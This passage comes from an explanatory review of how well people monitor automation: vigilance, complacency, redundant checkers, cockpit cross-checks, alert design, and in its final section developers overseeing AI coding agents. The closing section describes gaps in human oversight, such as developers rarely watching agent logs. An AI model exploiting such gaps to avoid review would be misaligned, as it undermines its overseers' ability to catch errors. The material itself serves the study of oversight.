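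The ratings came about three minutes before the failures on average, so a missed conflict cannot have caused the high rating that preceded it. But the researchers did not set the students' workload, and something else, such as a difficult spell of traffic, could have both raised the ratings and lowered performance. An earlier study by the same team, with 102 students and the more automated system, found no effect of workload. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the new study may have been better able to detect an effect because its participants reported higher workload.

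Older research with professional pilots also suggests that more work does not always mean worse detection. Gawron describes a 1977 experiment by Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry, in which 15 pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see the runway. The researchers varied the wind and let the autopilot control the aircraft's sideways movement, its descent, both or neither. In some landings, one of these two controls failed.

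Stronger gusts raised workload and lengthened detection times, but across all the conditions, detection time did not rise steadily with workload. Pilots took longer to detect a failure in a control they were operating by hand than in one they were monitoring, and every failure they missed altogether was in a control they were operating by hand. Ephrath and Curry concluded that the pilot's role affected detection separately from the workload that came with it.

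Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens found the reverse in a simpler laboratory task, where people followed a moving target on a screen. Those who controlled the system by hand noticed failures faster and more accurately than those who watched a machine control it. William Rouse offered an explanation that fits both results. Controlling a system by hand can help a person feel that it has changed, but only if the person has enough attention left to notice. A person landing in gusty wind may have too little attention left, unlike a person following a target on a screen.

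The kind of extra work matters too. Wickens and Kessel found that adding mental arithmetic made people worse at monitoring an automated system, while adding a second tracking task did not. For people controlling the system by hand, the second tracking task did more harm than the arithmetic. Monitoring and arithmetic both draw on perception and thought, so they compete with each other. A drone operator might therefore monitor worse while working out a new route than while doing a routine job with the mouse, even if both keep the operator equally busy.

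Too little work can also harm detection. Griffiths and colleagues describe the theory that low demands make people less engaged, so they take in less of what the automation is doing or have less attention available when it fails. Their results offer modest support. Among students whose automation resolved conflicts by itself, those who felt more engaged resolved the conflicts it missed faster, by 3.39 seconds for each point on a 10-point engagement scale. Gawron reports that loud noise, stimulants and the threat of an electric shock have improved performance in studies of people watching for rare signals, which suggests that such tasks leave people under-aroused.

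If both effects are real, detection should be best at some middle level of workload, though none of these studies shows where that level lies. A company that found its operators skipping checks could remove all their duties except monitoring. The queue would disappear, but the operators might then spend hours watching drones that have no faults.

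## Why do people miss rare failures even when they have time to look?

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines and sometimes missed them. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

Mackworth devised a test in which people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small equal steps. Their only task was to report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

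*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on how people get worse at detecting signals the longer they keep watch. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect. Other researchers have since found a similar decline in jumping spiders, and caffeine reduced it, so a lack of discipline is probably not the whole explanation.

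### What gets worse during a watch

An operator who catches fewer problems late in a shift may have become less willing to report doubtful cases, less able to tell problems from normal operation, or inattentive for part of the time. Signal detection theory can help distinguish these causes because each affects false alarms differently. Suppose an operator checking batteries starts the shift with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 and a midway threshold. The table shows what each change would do, using illustrative sizes.

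| Change during the shift | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| Threshold stricter by half a standard deviation | 69% | 7% |
| *d′* lower by 20%, threshold still midway | 79% | 21% |
| No attention during 10% of checks | 76% | 14% |

By the late 1970s, the evidence pointed mainly to a stricter threshold. Klein and Feltmate quote a review by John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, which found that the stricter threshold often accounted for the whole decline in hits. When sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. But a 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in most of their 138 test conditions.

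Critics replied that many of these losses of sensitivity might not be real. Participants in vigilance experiments often raise almost no false alarms, so if they become stricter about what counts as a signal, their hit rate drops while their false alarm rate barely moves. The calculated *d′* then falls even if their sensitivity has not changed. When researchers reanalyzed one large data set with a different method, they found evidence of lapses, in which people failed to respond, rather than lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think a real loss of sensitivity should not be ruled out, and they doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

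People may become stricter about what they report because they learn how rare the signals are. They tend to expect too many at first, then report fewer as their expectations fall, and an analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. The adjustment is often sensible, since most alarms about a rare problem are false, but it also makes them miss more real signals.

Lapses in monitoring may come from mind wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated approaches with different amounts of automation. When the automation did more and the pilots had no need to interact with it, they were more inclined to think about unrelated matters, even though they could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight.

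These results apply only partly to drone supervision. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, whereas a low battery reading may stay on the screen for minutes. In a 1971 book, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline for signals that remain visible. The vigilance decrement is therefore a better explanation for missing a brief flicker on the display than for overlooking a reading that has been wrong for five minutes.

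### Controlling and watching

Watching can also put people at a disadvantage before they have had time to get bored. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tested five student pilots in trials of only two and a half minutes, with several failures each. The students used a hand control to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched an autopilot do it. The researchers adjusted the autopilot to track about as accurately as each student.

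Normally, pushing the stick mostly set the cursor's speed, but after a failure it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, which is harder to control. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't pull it within six seconds, the system returned to normal and the researchers counted a miss.

All five students responded faster when they were controlling the cursor. In an earlier experiment by Laurence Young, monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change. But the students in the 1977 experiment were not more accurate when controlling. Without any extra task, they caught an average of about 48% of failures when controlling and 69% when watching, with similar false alarm rates. Wickens and Kessel saw this largely as a trade of accuracy for speed. In their later experiments, controllers were more accurate as well as faster.

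They attributed the speed to the students' ability to feel their own hand movements. After a failure, a student who was controlling the cursor began to move the stick faster to compensate and could feel this within a second or two, while a student watching the autopilot had only the display. This might also explain why Ephrath and Curry's pilots did better as monitors, since the failures in that experiment pushed the aircraft gradually off course and did not require a new way of handling the controls.

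A later test cast doubt on this explanation. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens removed the stick's resistance, expecting people to feel their own movements less clearly and so detect fewer failures, but detection did not get worse. Taking part in control still seems to help people notice some failures, but it is unclear how.

### When the automation is usually right

In real supervision, failures are much rarer than one every half minute. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied automation that people could come to rely on. In four 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

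For some participants, the automated routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. But when participants had no steering or fuel to manage, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

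The participants could evidently recognize a failure when they looked for one, but those who had a steady routine probably looked less often when they had other work to do. Gawron describes a later experiment that compared people who watched for engine malfunctions themselves with people who supervised automation that did so. The first group detected 70% of the malfunctions and the second less than 40%. Pilots did somewhat better than the second group but still detected less than 60%.

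A human-automation team can catch more malfunctions than a person working alone, even if its operator monitors poorly. If automation catches a hypothetical 90% of malfunctions and the operator catches 40% of the rest, together they catch 94%, compared with 70% for a person working alone. The operator's low detection rate matters most when the few malfunctions that automation misses are also the most dangerous.

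Real automation may fail far less often than the routines in these experiments. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to such conditions by testing whether people could detect a single failure. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising three automated search feeds, which worked perfectly except for one missed target and one false alarm.

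Only 34% of participants caught the target the automation missed, while 67% caught its false alarm. This may be because a false alarm draws attention to what the person needs to check. When automation misses something, the display looks the same as when there is nothing to find. A drone operator would have the same trouble if software wrongly cleared a weak battery, because the clearance would look like any other.

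Participants who detected the failures looked longer at the center feed and returned to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also moved their eyes in a more complex pattern in the two minutes around it. Some of this extra looking may have come after they noticed the problem, so it doesn't show that a different scanning habit would have helped the others.

The participants' trust also fell when they detected a failure and rose when they did not. This could make later failures harder to catch, because someone who overlooks a failure sees only apparently perfect work and so has reason to check even less.

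### Moray's objection

A miss like this does not by itself show that the operator was complacent, in the sense of checking the system too little. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that even an ideal observer would check a reliable system rarely, and so would miss some of its failures.

Suppose a drone's navigation fails once in 1,000 flight hours, and the operator can correct a failure only within four minutes of its start. (All figures are invented.) The chance that a failure began in the four minutes before a given check is 1 in 15,000. If an uncorrected failure costs $10,000 and the operator recognizes 84% of failures, the check is worth 56 cents on average. It takes 30 seconds, which costs 33 cents at a wage of $40 an hour, so the operator should make it.

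If the navigation becomes ten times more reliable, the same check is worth less than 6 cents. An ideal operator would then spend the 30 seconds on something else and miss navigation failures. But if an uncorrected failure might injure someone, at a cost of $1 million, the check would be worth about $5.60 and the operator should make it. Whether someone is complacent depends on the cost of a failure as well as how often the automation fails.

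Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) consider it somewhat circular to infer complacency from errors alone, since complacency is supposed to explain those errors. Their definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* takes account of this problem. Under it, a person is complacent only if they are monitoring an automated system, check it less often than some standard requires, and perform poorly as a result.

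According to Merritt and colleagues, eye tracking has shown that people who missed automation failures looked at the relevant part of the screen less than people who caught them. Two attempts to fix this by moving the monitoring display to the center of the screen did not work. People seem to focus on the manual tasks because of what they are trying to get done, regardless of where the displays are.

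But people who check less than others are not necessarily checking too little. In the 1993 experiment, the people with changing automation showed that better detection was possible. To establish that the others were complacent, the researchers would also need to show that the extra checks justified taking attention away from steering and fuel. Without a standard for how much checking is enough, complacency is a plausible interpretation of the results, but the experiment did not measure it.

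The objection does not apply to every operator who misses a failure, though. Unlike an ideal observer, who knows how often the automation fails, a real operator has to estimate the rate from the failures they notice. If the operator in the example notices only a third of the failures in the less reliable navigation system, a check worth 56 cents will seem worth 19. The operator will stop making it, even though it is still worth the time. An employer could correct the estimate by telling operators about the failures they missed, which resembles the feedback that helped Mackworth's participants.

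### Looking without understanding

An operator can check often enough and still miss a failure because they no longer fully understand the readings. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". People who have handed control to automation can lose track of what it is doing and why, and may then be slow to notice a problem or unable to decide how to respond.

Gouraud and colleagues explain the problem in terms of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Inattention mainly affects perception, but a person can also read a display correctly and fail to understand what it means.

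An airliner crashed near Mont Sainte-Odile in France after its pilots selected the wrong units for the descent, which made the aircraft come down much more steeply than they intended. The display showed the number without its units, which appeared only on the selection button. Looking at the number more often would not have revealed the mistake to pilots who believed it meant something else.

Experiments with air traffic controllers have found similar effects without such a misleading display. Controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In another passive monitoring experiment, controllers were slower to answer questions about the traffic, and they remembered less of it as the number of aircraft increased.

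A maritime experiment that Gawron describes comes closer to showing what people lose when a machine does the reasoning. Thirty students handled disturbances in an automated system. Some used a support program that required them to enter values from the affected parts before it gave advice, while others used one that made the diagnosis by itself. Both programs gave the same advice, but the students with the fully automatic one took more wrong actions. When the students then worked without the programs, those who had entered values approached problems in a more structured way.

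Complacency and loss of understanding can reinforce each other, since a person who looks less will know less about the current situation. However, they need different remedies. Scheduling compulsory checks might help an operator who looks too rarely, but it would do little for one who sees a battery charge of "70%" thirty times an hour and no longer thinks about how far it will take each drone.

### The lumberjack dispute

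If automation takes people out of the loop, more of it should make its failures harder to handle. Christopher Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation, meaning that the machine does more of the work or makes more of the decisions, should improve people's performance and reduce their workload while it works. When it fails, they should perform worse than people who had less automation.

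The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two others. It combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation and measured either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one. As predicted, more automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with less situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed.

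Few of these studies put professional operators in realistic settings, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) argued that the pattern did not hold there. They tested eight professional crews in a nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed a test procedure for the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. In each scenario, a relief valve stuck open.

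More automation did not significantly change how well or how fast the crews responded. The crews scored higher on the researchers' measure of situation awareness when they had more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and two others pointed out in a 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the valve had failed while the software supporting the crews kept working as designed. Software that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a faulty valve, but this would be little evidence of how they would cope if the software itself gave bad advice.

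Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with the response to failure, and that the operators had reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

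Mica Endsley, an engineer known for work on situation awareness, accepted most of these criticisms but not the one about the valve. She thought the stuck valve resembled many real automation failures. She argued that the crews would have expected trouble after the first one, and that a questionnaire at the end of a scenario could not show what they had known when the failure occurred. She also cited 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that involved automation. By her count, 58% of them included a loss of situation awareness or people being out of the loop.

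Jamieson and Skraaning argued in a 2024 rejoinder that the stuck valve was not an isolated event, because it came up again during later disturbances in the same scenario while the crews were handling other problems. Many crews did not find the simple solution or failed to apply it again, so expecting a fault had not made the task easy. The researchers had also added data from two more scenarios, which they calculated gave the test 94% statistical power, and still found no significant effect on performance or response time.

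The larger analysis weakens the complaint about sample size, although a statistical power calculation assumes an effect of a certain size, and a smaller one could still go undetected. It does not answer the objection about the valve, because a crew that loses its procedure software, or receives a wrong instruction from it, faces a different problem from a crew that uses working software to deal with a broken valve. Endsley's accident figures show that experienced crews do lose track of automation, but they leave out the flights on which automation prevented an accident, and they cannot show whether less automation would have led to fewer accidents.

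The lumberjack effect therefore has good support from laboratory studies, but nobody has shown that it holds generally for professionals running complex systems. A drone company should not assume that each added automatic function will make its operators worse at handling failures, or that experience will protect them. It would have to test how its own operators respond when the software that normally helps them is wrong.

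### Poor monitors or poor monitoring jobs

In her 2026 talk, Pritchett summed up the problem by saying that people are poor monitors. The idea goes back at least to the 1951 Fitts report, a study of human engineering in air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Neogi and colleagues read that report more narrowly, as showing that people are poor *passive* monitors and that much depends on how designers arrange the work.

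Most of the experiments support the narrower reading. Mackworth's participants did better with breaks and feedback, and Parasuraman's participants detected failures well when they had no other tasks. The maritime students made fewer mistakes when the software gave them something to do before it gave advice. If people were simply bad at monitoring, these changes should have made little difference.

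How well a person monitors a system also depends on how the system fails. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment in which pilots supervised an autopilot during simulated landings. When the autopilot silently stopped controlling the aircraft, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures, or 18%. When it made the aircraft drift slowly, they missed 5 of 216, or about 2%. In a later simulator experiment with 24 pilots, pilots responded within five seconds to a fault that rolled the aircraft quickly, but the slowest response to a gradually drifting attitude indicator took more than four minutes.

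Still, people miss some failures even under a better arrangement. The participants who watched for engine malfunctions without automation missed 30% of them. Pritchett's version is a fair warning to a designer who plans to automate a job and leave a person to watch for whatever goes wrong, but as a general statement about people, it puts too much of the blame on them.

Making the monitor more active also adds work. Estimating the charge a trip needs before seeing the software's answer would probably keep a drone operator's understanding fresh, as entering values seems to have done for the maritime students. But this duplicates the software's work, so an operator with thirty drones could do it only for a sample and would have to monitor the rest in the ordinary way.

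## Do extra monitors and alerts close the gap?

If one operator cannot check thirty drones thoroughly, a company can assign a second operator to the same drones or install software that raises alerts. Either will catch some of the problems that the first operator misses, but fewer if the two monitors tend to miss the same ones. Both options also create extra work and false alarms.

### The arithmetic of a second monitor

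Suppose two operators each catch 70% of weak batteries and their misses are independent. (The battery and drone figures in this section are invented.) Both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so together they catch 91%. A third such operator would raise the total to 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the same calculation but warns that people who do the same job are rarely independent.

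Shared data is one reason. Suppose 20% of weak batteries look normal in the data that both operators use, perhaps because a faulty gauge reports too much charge. An operator who catches 70% of all weak batteries must then be catching 87.5% of the visible ones. Two such operators together catch

0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) ≈ 79%

A third operator would add only about one percentage point, and no number of operators could detect more than 80% of the faults. A separate voltage sensor that exposed half of the hidden faults would raise that limit to 90%, so the company might do better to buy the sensor than to hire a third operator.

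A second operator also adds false alarms. If either operator can hold a drone back, and each wrongly holds back 10% of sound drones, the pair will hold back 19% of them (1 − 0.9²). Requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to 1% but reduce the hit rate to 49%.

Part of the gain from a second operator therefore comes from raising the alarm more readily. One operator with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate has a *d′* of about 1.8. That operator could catch 82% of weak batteries alone by lowering the threshold until the false alarm rate reached 19%. The second operator contributes only the rise from 82% to 91%, and doubles the checking time.

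### Social loafing

People may also check less when they know that someone else is checking. Psychologists call this social loafing and have observed it in people clapping or pulling a rope together.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, studied 36 people working in a simulated chemical plant. Besides two other tasks, participants had to compare an automated system's diagnoses with the raw data. Some did this alone. Others understood that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

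Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real gain from 112 to 125, so it is better evidence that people make less effort with a partner than that a second person adds nothing.

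The automation never failed in that experiment, but it did in the two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and even their combined performance was no better than one person's. When partners instead expected feedback on their individual performance after the session, each monitored about as well as a person working alone, and their combined performance was better.

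The effect of a 25% drop depends on how good the monitors were to begin with. If a person working alone catches 70% of failures, the drop leaves each partner with 52.5%, and two independent partners would still catch 77% between them. If a person working alone catches 90%, each partner falls to 67.5% and the pair would catch 89%, so adding a second monitor doesn't improve detection.

The feedback came too late to help during the session, so the expectation of it must have made the difference. A drone company could create the same expectation by recording which operator checked which battery and reviewing the record with each operator. Cymek and colleagues also cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who warned against simply adding people. He calculated that if each new member makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three outperform one person, but a large enough crew does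 worse.

### When pairs do work

In her 2024 experiments, Cymek found much less loafing. Participants searched 320 blurred images for a rare target, the letter E, in a task modeled on breast cancer screening. Some worked alone, and others believed they were one of two inspectors examining the images in turn. Cymek then combined the partners' results.

Pairs found 71% of the targets when neither inspector could see the other's marks, while people working alone found 40%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would together have found about 64%, so the partners had not slacked off. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

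In another experiment, the inspector who went second could see marks that seemed to come from their partner. The marks were always correct until the last quarter of the session, when they stopped appearing. Inspectors who went second spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for those who went first. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, while people working alone found 36%.

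Unlike the people in the chemical plant, these participants had no other tasks. Cymek suggests that a high workload may make people more likely to leave work to a partner, though the experiments also differed in other ways. A drone operator who also answers calls and approves departures is probably more like the people in the chemical plant.

The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Some believed a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects it found, while the others worked alone.

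The robot marked about 95% of the defects but left five near the end unmarked. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, so the students with a robot partner seem to have paid less attention to what they looked at. The robot and a student together still caught about 98% of all the defects. If the student had been as attentive as those working alone, they would have caught about 99%, roughly halving the number of missed defects.

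### Cross-checks in the cockpit

Airlines train pilots to check each other and require some of these checks in their procedures. In crew resource management training, pilots learn to divide the work, share what they know and question each other's actions, including the captain's. Under the procedures, one pilot flies while the other monitors and makes set callouts, for example when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. When one pilot enters a new altitude, the other has to verify it.

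For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from procedure he could see, however minor. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 involved monitoring: 211 late or missing callouts, 113 omitted verifications and 67 cases of pilots not watching the aircraft.

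The crews caught and corrected 18% of the 899 deviations. They caught 35% of the deviations in operating procedures such as setting up the aircraft's systems, but only 6% of those in monitoring and one of the 113 omitted verifications. An omitted check leaves no visible sign, unlike a wrong switch position, which the crew can see until someone corrects it.

These figures make crews look worse than they are. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots made errors on well under 1% of their opportunities. On the flights whose outcomes they examined, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard, and 9% led to an undesired state such as a wrong speed or heading. Other researchers, who probably ignored more of the trivial cases, found that crews caught 36% of errors on real flights and 63% in a simulator.

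Pilots may have noticed some of the uncaught errors without mentioning them. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, but first officers caught only 12.1%. First officers may find it harder to challenge a superior, a problem that crew resource management is supposed to solve.

In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe a first officer who swapped two digits of a heading while the captain was steering onto the runway. The captain was too busy to verify the number, and Berman had to speak up. Berman and Dismukes conclude that monitoring tends to disappear when pilots need it most.

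They also found 48 cases in which pilots merged two checks into one. The procedure was to set the switches from memory and then confirm them with a checklist, but these pilots skipped all or part of the first step and set the switches as they read the list. People find it hard to check something carefully twice in a few minutes, because the repetition feels like a waste of time. Redundancy can therefore fail even when the same person does both checks.

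Pilots leave out some checks on purpose. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights in one large archive of cockpit observations. Omitted altitude callouts were among the most common departures. Berman and Dismukes think that skipping this callout to answer air traffic control may sometimes be reasonable, though it removes a safeguard.

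Poor monitoring also appeared in 31 of 37 accidents that US investigators reviewed in 1994, according to the presentation *Flight Path Monitoring*. But Berman saw an average of 6.5 monitoring deviations per flight, and all of those flights ended safely, so a lapse in monitoring rarely causes an accident without some other failure.

Berman and Dismukes doubt that telling pilots to follow the rules will help much. They recommend removing needless repetition from checklists and having pilots point to each item as they confirm it. Pointing works because it takes a few extra seconds, but that leaves a busy pilot less time for other tasks.

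### Alerts that justify an interruption

Software can examine every piece of incoming data without slackening, but deciding what to pass on to the user is difficult. Wilkins and colleagues, whose software monitored Army units and robot teams, point out that raising an alert for every possible problem is easy, but users would soon ignore such a system. Their software estimates how valuable each alert would be to the user and presents only alerts worth the interruption.

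A simple version of this idea compares two costs. If *p* is the chance that the problem is real, *B* the benefit of telling the operator now, and *C* the cost of the interruption, the software should raise the alert when

*p* × *B* > *C*

An 8% chance of saving $500 is worth $40, which easily justifies taking 30 seconds of an idle operator's time but may not justify distracting an operator who is guiding another drone away from a crowd. The software therefore has to estimate what the operator is doing, and if it is wrong, it will either interrupt at a bad moment or hold back an important alert.

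Repeated alerts are another problem. A drone that is two minutes late will soon be three minutes late, then four, and simple software would report each added minute as a new event. Wilkins and colleagues found that avoiding such repetition was a common challenge.

Experts found few of the system's alerts unwanted, but that result does not cover problems that produced no alert. The software misses some of these by design, because it filters out events classified as unimportant. It cannot respond to a report that never arrives, although it can warn that communications may have failed. It also has to skip analyses that take too long. In the Army system, for example, Wilkins and colleagues used only coarse terrain data because detailed projections required too much computing. They expected the human to allow for missing information, which returns part of the monitoring to the person the software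 was meant to relieve.

### When most alarms are false

Because serious problems are rare, even a good alarm system may produce mostly false alarms. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people acted on alarms without question less often when a smaller share of the alarms were true. They also checked the underlying information more often when the automation performed worse.

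False alarms take up time even when operators don't ignore them. If an operator spends 30 seconds checking each alarm and one in twelve is real, the operator spends an average of six minutes checking alarms for each real problem. An operator who has only four minutes to respond to a draining battery may still be checking false alarms when that time runs out.

A reliable alarm has a different drawback. Schuler found that people relied more on an alarm's silence when silence more often meant that all was well. This reliance is sensible, but it makes them less likely to find a problem that the alarm has missed.

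An alert can give the operator more to go on by stating how likely the problem is. In the earlier battery example, drones with sound batteries returned with 50% charge on average and those with degraded batteries with 30%, and one departure in 60 involved a degraded battery. An ordinary alarm set at 40% treats all the following readings alike:

| Charge after the last flight | Chance that the battery is degraded |
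|---|---|
| 40% | 2% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 10% | 87% |

Seeing these chances helps an operator set priorities, such as dealing with the drone at 10% first, but it does not improve the evidence. Only 16% of degraded batteries return with 20% charge or less, so an operator who responds only to the more certain alerts will miss most of the faults.

Schuler tested more general likelihood information, which told people how far they could trust the automation overall. Participants who received it adjusted their behavior only slightly faster than those who learned from experience. They also accepted some loss of accuracy to spend more time on their other task, so even well-informed people may not give an alarm the attention its designer expects.

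### Machines that ask for help

Designers can make the machine report when it can't handle a situation, instead of having a person watch for trouble. Brinkmann, a writer for Aerospace America, reported a talk in which Pritchett called for autonomous assistants that "know their limits and when to call for help." Pritchett compared them to a subordinate who can do a job without constant supervision.

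This could save a lot of time. If an operator spends 30 seconds checking each of 60 departures, the checks take half an hour. If the drones flag only five departures for the operator to check, the checks take two and a half minutes.

However, the operator will then find only the problems that the machine detects. The batteries of the drone that fell at Ledbury indicated 75% charge, so software that relied on the reading would have had no basis for requesting help. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues from aviation examples that automation should show pilots whether its data are valid, whether it is approaching an operating limit and how they can intervene. A pilot with this information would not have to depend entirely on the machine to request help.

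Pritchett and Mumaw offer arguments rather than measurements, but Waymo's experience during the San Francisco power cut gives some evidence of the drawbacks. Its cars sent requests for confirmation faster than remote workers could answer them. A car can wait in the road for an answer, though this delays the traffic behind it, but a drone waiting in the air keeps using its battery.

Designers also have to decide how much doubt should prompt a request. This is the same choice of threshold as for any alert, because a needless request is a false alarm.

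### Telling teammates before they ask

Team members can also help a monitor by sending information before anyone asks for it. Researchers call this pushing information, and they call asking for it pulling. With pushing, a monitor does not need to know what to ask, which matters when the monitor does not yet know there is a problem.

In one experiment, 22 teams flew a simulated reconnaissance drone and photographed targets. Each team had two people and a pilot they believed was an AI, but who was actually a trained experimenter. Sometimes a display failed, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood instructions or left for the next target too soon. Each team had to notice the failure and get the right information to the right member in time.

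The best teams pushed information 1.18 times a minute when everything was working, 1.59 times when a display failed and 2.04 times when the pilot failed. The weakest teams' rates were 0.94, 1.42 and 1.50, so they responded only slightly more to the pilot's failures than to a broken display. Nobody told the teams how much information to push, so the best teams may have pushed more because they understood the situation better. The experiment does not show that a weak team would improve by pushing more.

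Every message also takes time to read. If thirty drones each sent the operator one message a minute, and each message took three seconds to read, the operator would need 90 seconds to read one minute's messages. Sending information unprompted works best when the sender knows what the receiver needs. If the sender guesses wrong, the message interrupts the receiver without helping.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

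Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person has too much to do and hands them back when the person has too little. In principle, this could prevent both the overload that delays checks and the idleness that lets attention drift.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested adaptive automation with 24 US Army aviators, who had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, track a target and manage fuel all at once. Software estimated each aviator's workload from the tasks under way and used limits on that estimate to determine when a task should switch between the aviator and the automation. The software made the switch itself in some sessions and suggested it in others, leaving the decision to the aviator.

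The researchers paused the simulation to ask the aviators what was going on. On comprehension questions, aviators averaged 0.85 and 0.82 out of 1 in the two conditions where they controlled the handoffs, and 0.70 and 0.57 in the two where the software did. One of the questions was which tasks the software had recently taken over. People who have just approved a change should find that easier to answer, so part of the difference may reflect memory of their own decisions.

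Half of the sessions also included a panel that explained the software's workload estimates and limits. Vogl and colleagues conclude that this panel raised workload and made aviators worse at multitasking and at predicting what would happen next. Yet the average scores they report for both skills were better with the panel. Prediction scores were 0.72 and 0.54 with it and 0.21 and 0.36 without it. Their advice to hide such explanations in demanding flight needs another test before designers rely on it.

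Every session used adaptive automation, so the study cannot show whether it helped or hurt the aviators' performance. The study also avoided the difficulty of measuring workload from body signals, which are noisy and vary from person to person. Vogl and colleagues used a model of the tasks instead, but a task model can be wrong about the person. In the study of Wing's pilots, the model predicted severe overload while the sensors showed mostly normal workload. Adaptive software that relied on that model would have kept taking work away from pilots who were coping well.

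Letting the operator decide whether to hand off a task protects against such mistakes, but it adds a decision at what may be the busiest moment. A forced handoff removes that decision but leaves the operator to work out what has changed. Either way, the operator remains responsible for the task and has to monitor it.

When the aviators controlled the handoffs, they spent about 12 to 14% of their viewing time monitoring fuel management while it was automated, compared with 18 to 33% when the software had taken it over by itself. Vogl and colleagues treat the lower figures as a sign of healthy trust, but they designed the automation to perform at only about 80%, and an aviator who looks at it less often has less chance of catching its mistakes.

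## Do the same limits apply when people supervise AI software agents?

A person who delegates work to an AI software agent is in a similar position to a drone operator. The agent is a program in which a language model plans the steps of a task, carries them out on a computer and adjusts to the results. It might fix a fault in a website or look up the price of museum tickets. The agent has the authority to act, but the person is still responsible for the outcome, so someone has to check the work. Research on how well people do this is recent, and most of it concerns programmers.

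### Approving, watching and reviewing

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on mid-2025 interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Before a task, the developers set limits, such as files the agent must never delete, and many worked out a plan with the agent. They could watch the agent's log while it worked, but rarely did. They did most of their checking afterwards, when they reviewed the finished code.

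Many agents also stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The person then monitors when the agent asks, like the remote workers who respond to requests from Waymo's cars.

Supervising a software agent differs from a pilot's work. The agent doesn't run out of battery while it waits for an answer, and a developer can often undo bad code by going back to the previous version. But a developer may have to read hundreds of lines of unfamiliar code, while a pilot compares a few readings with known limits. There may also be no agreed standard for a correct result.

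### Too much information to read

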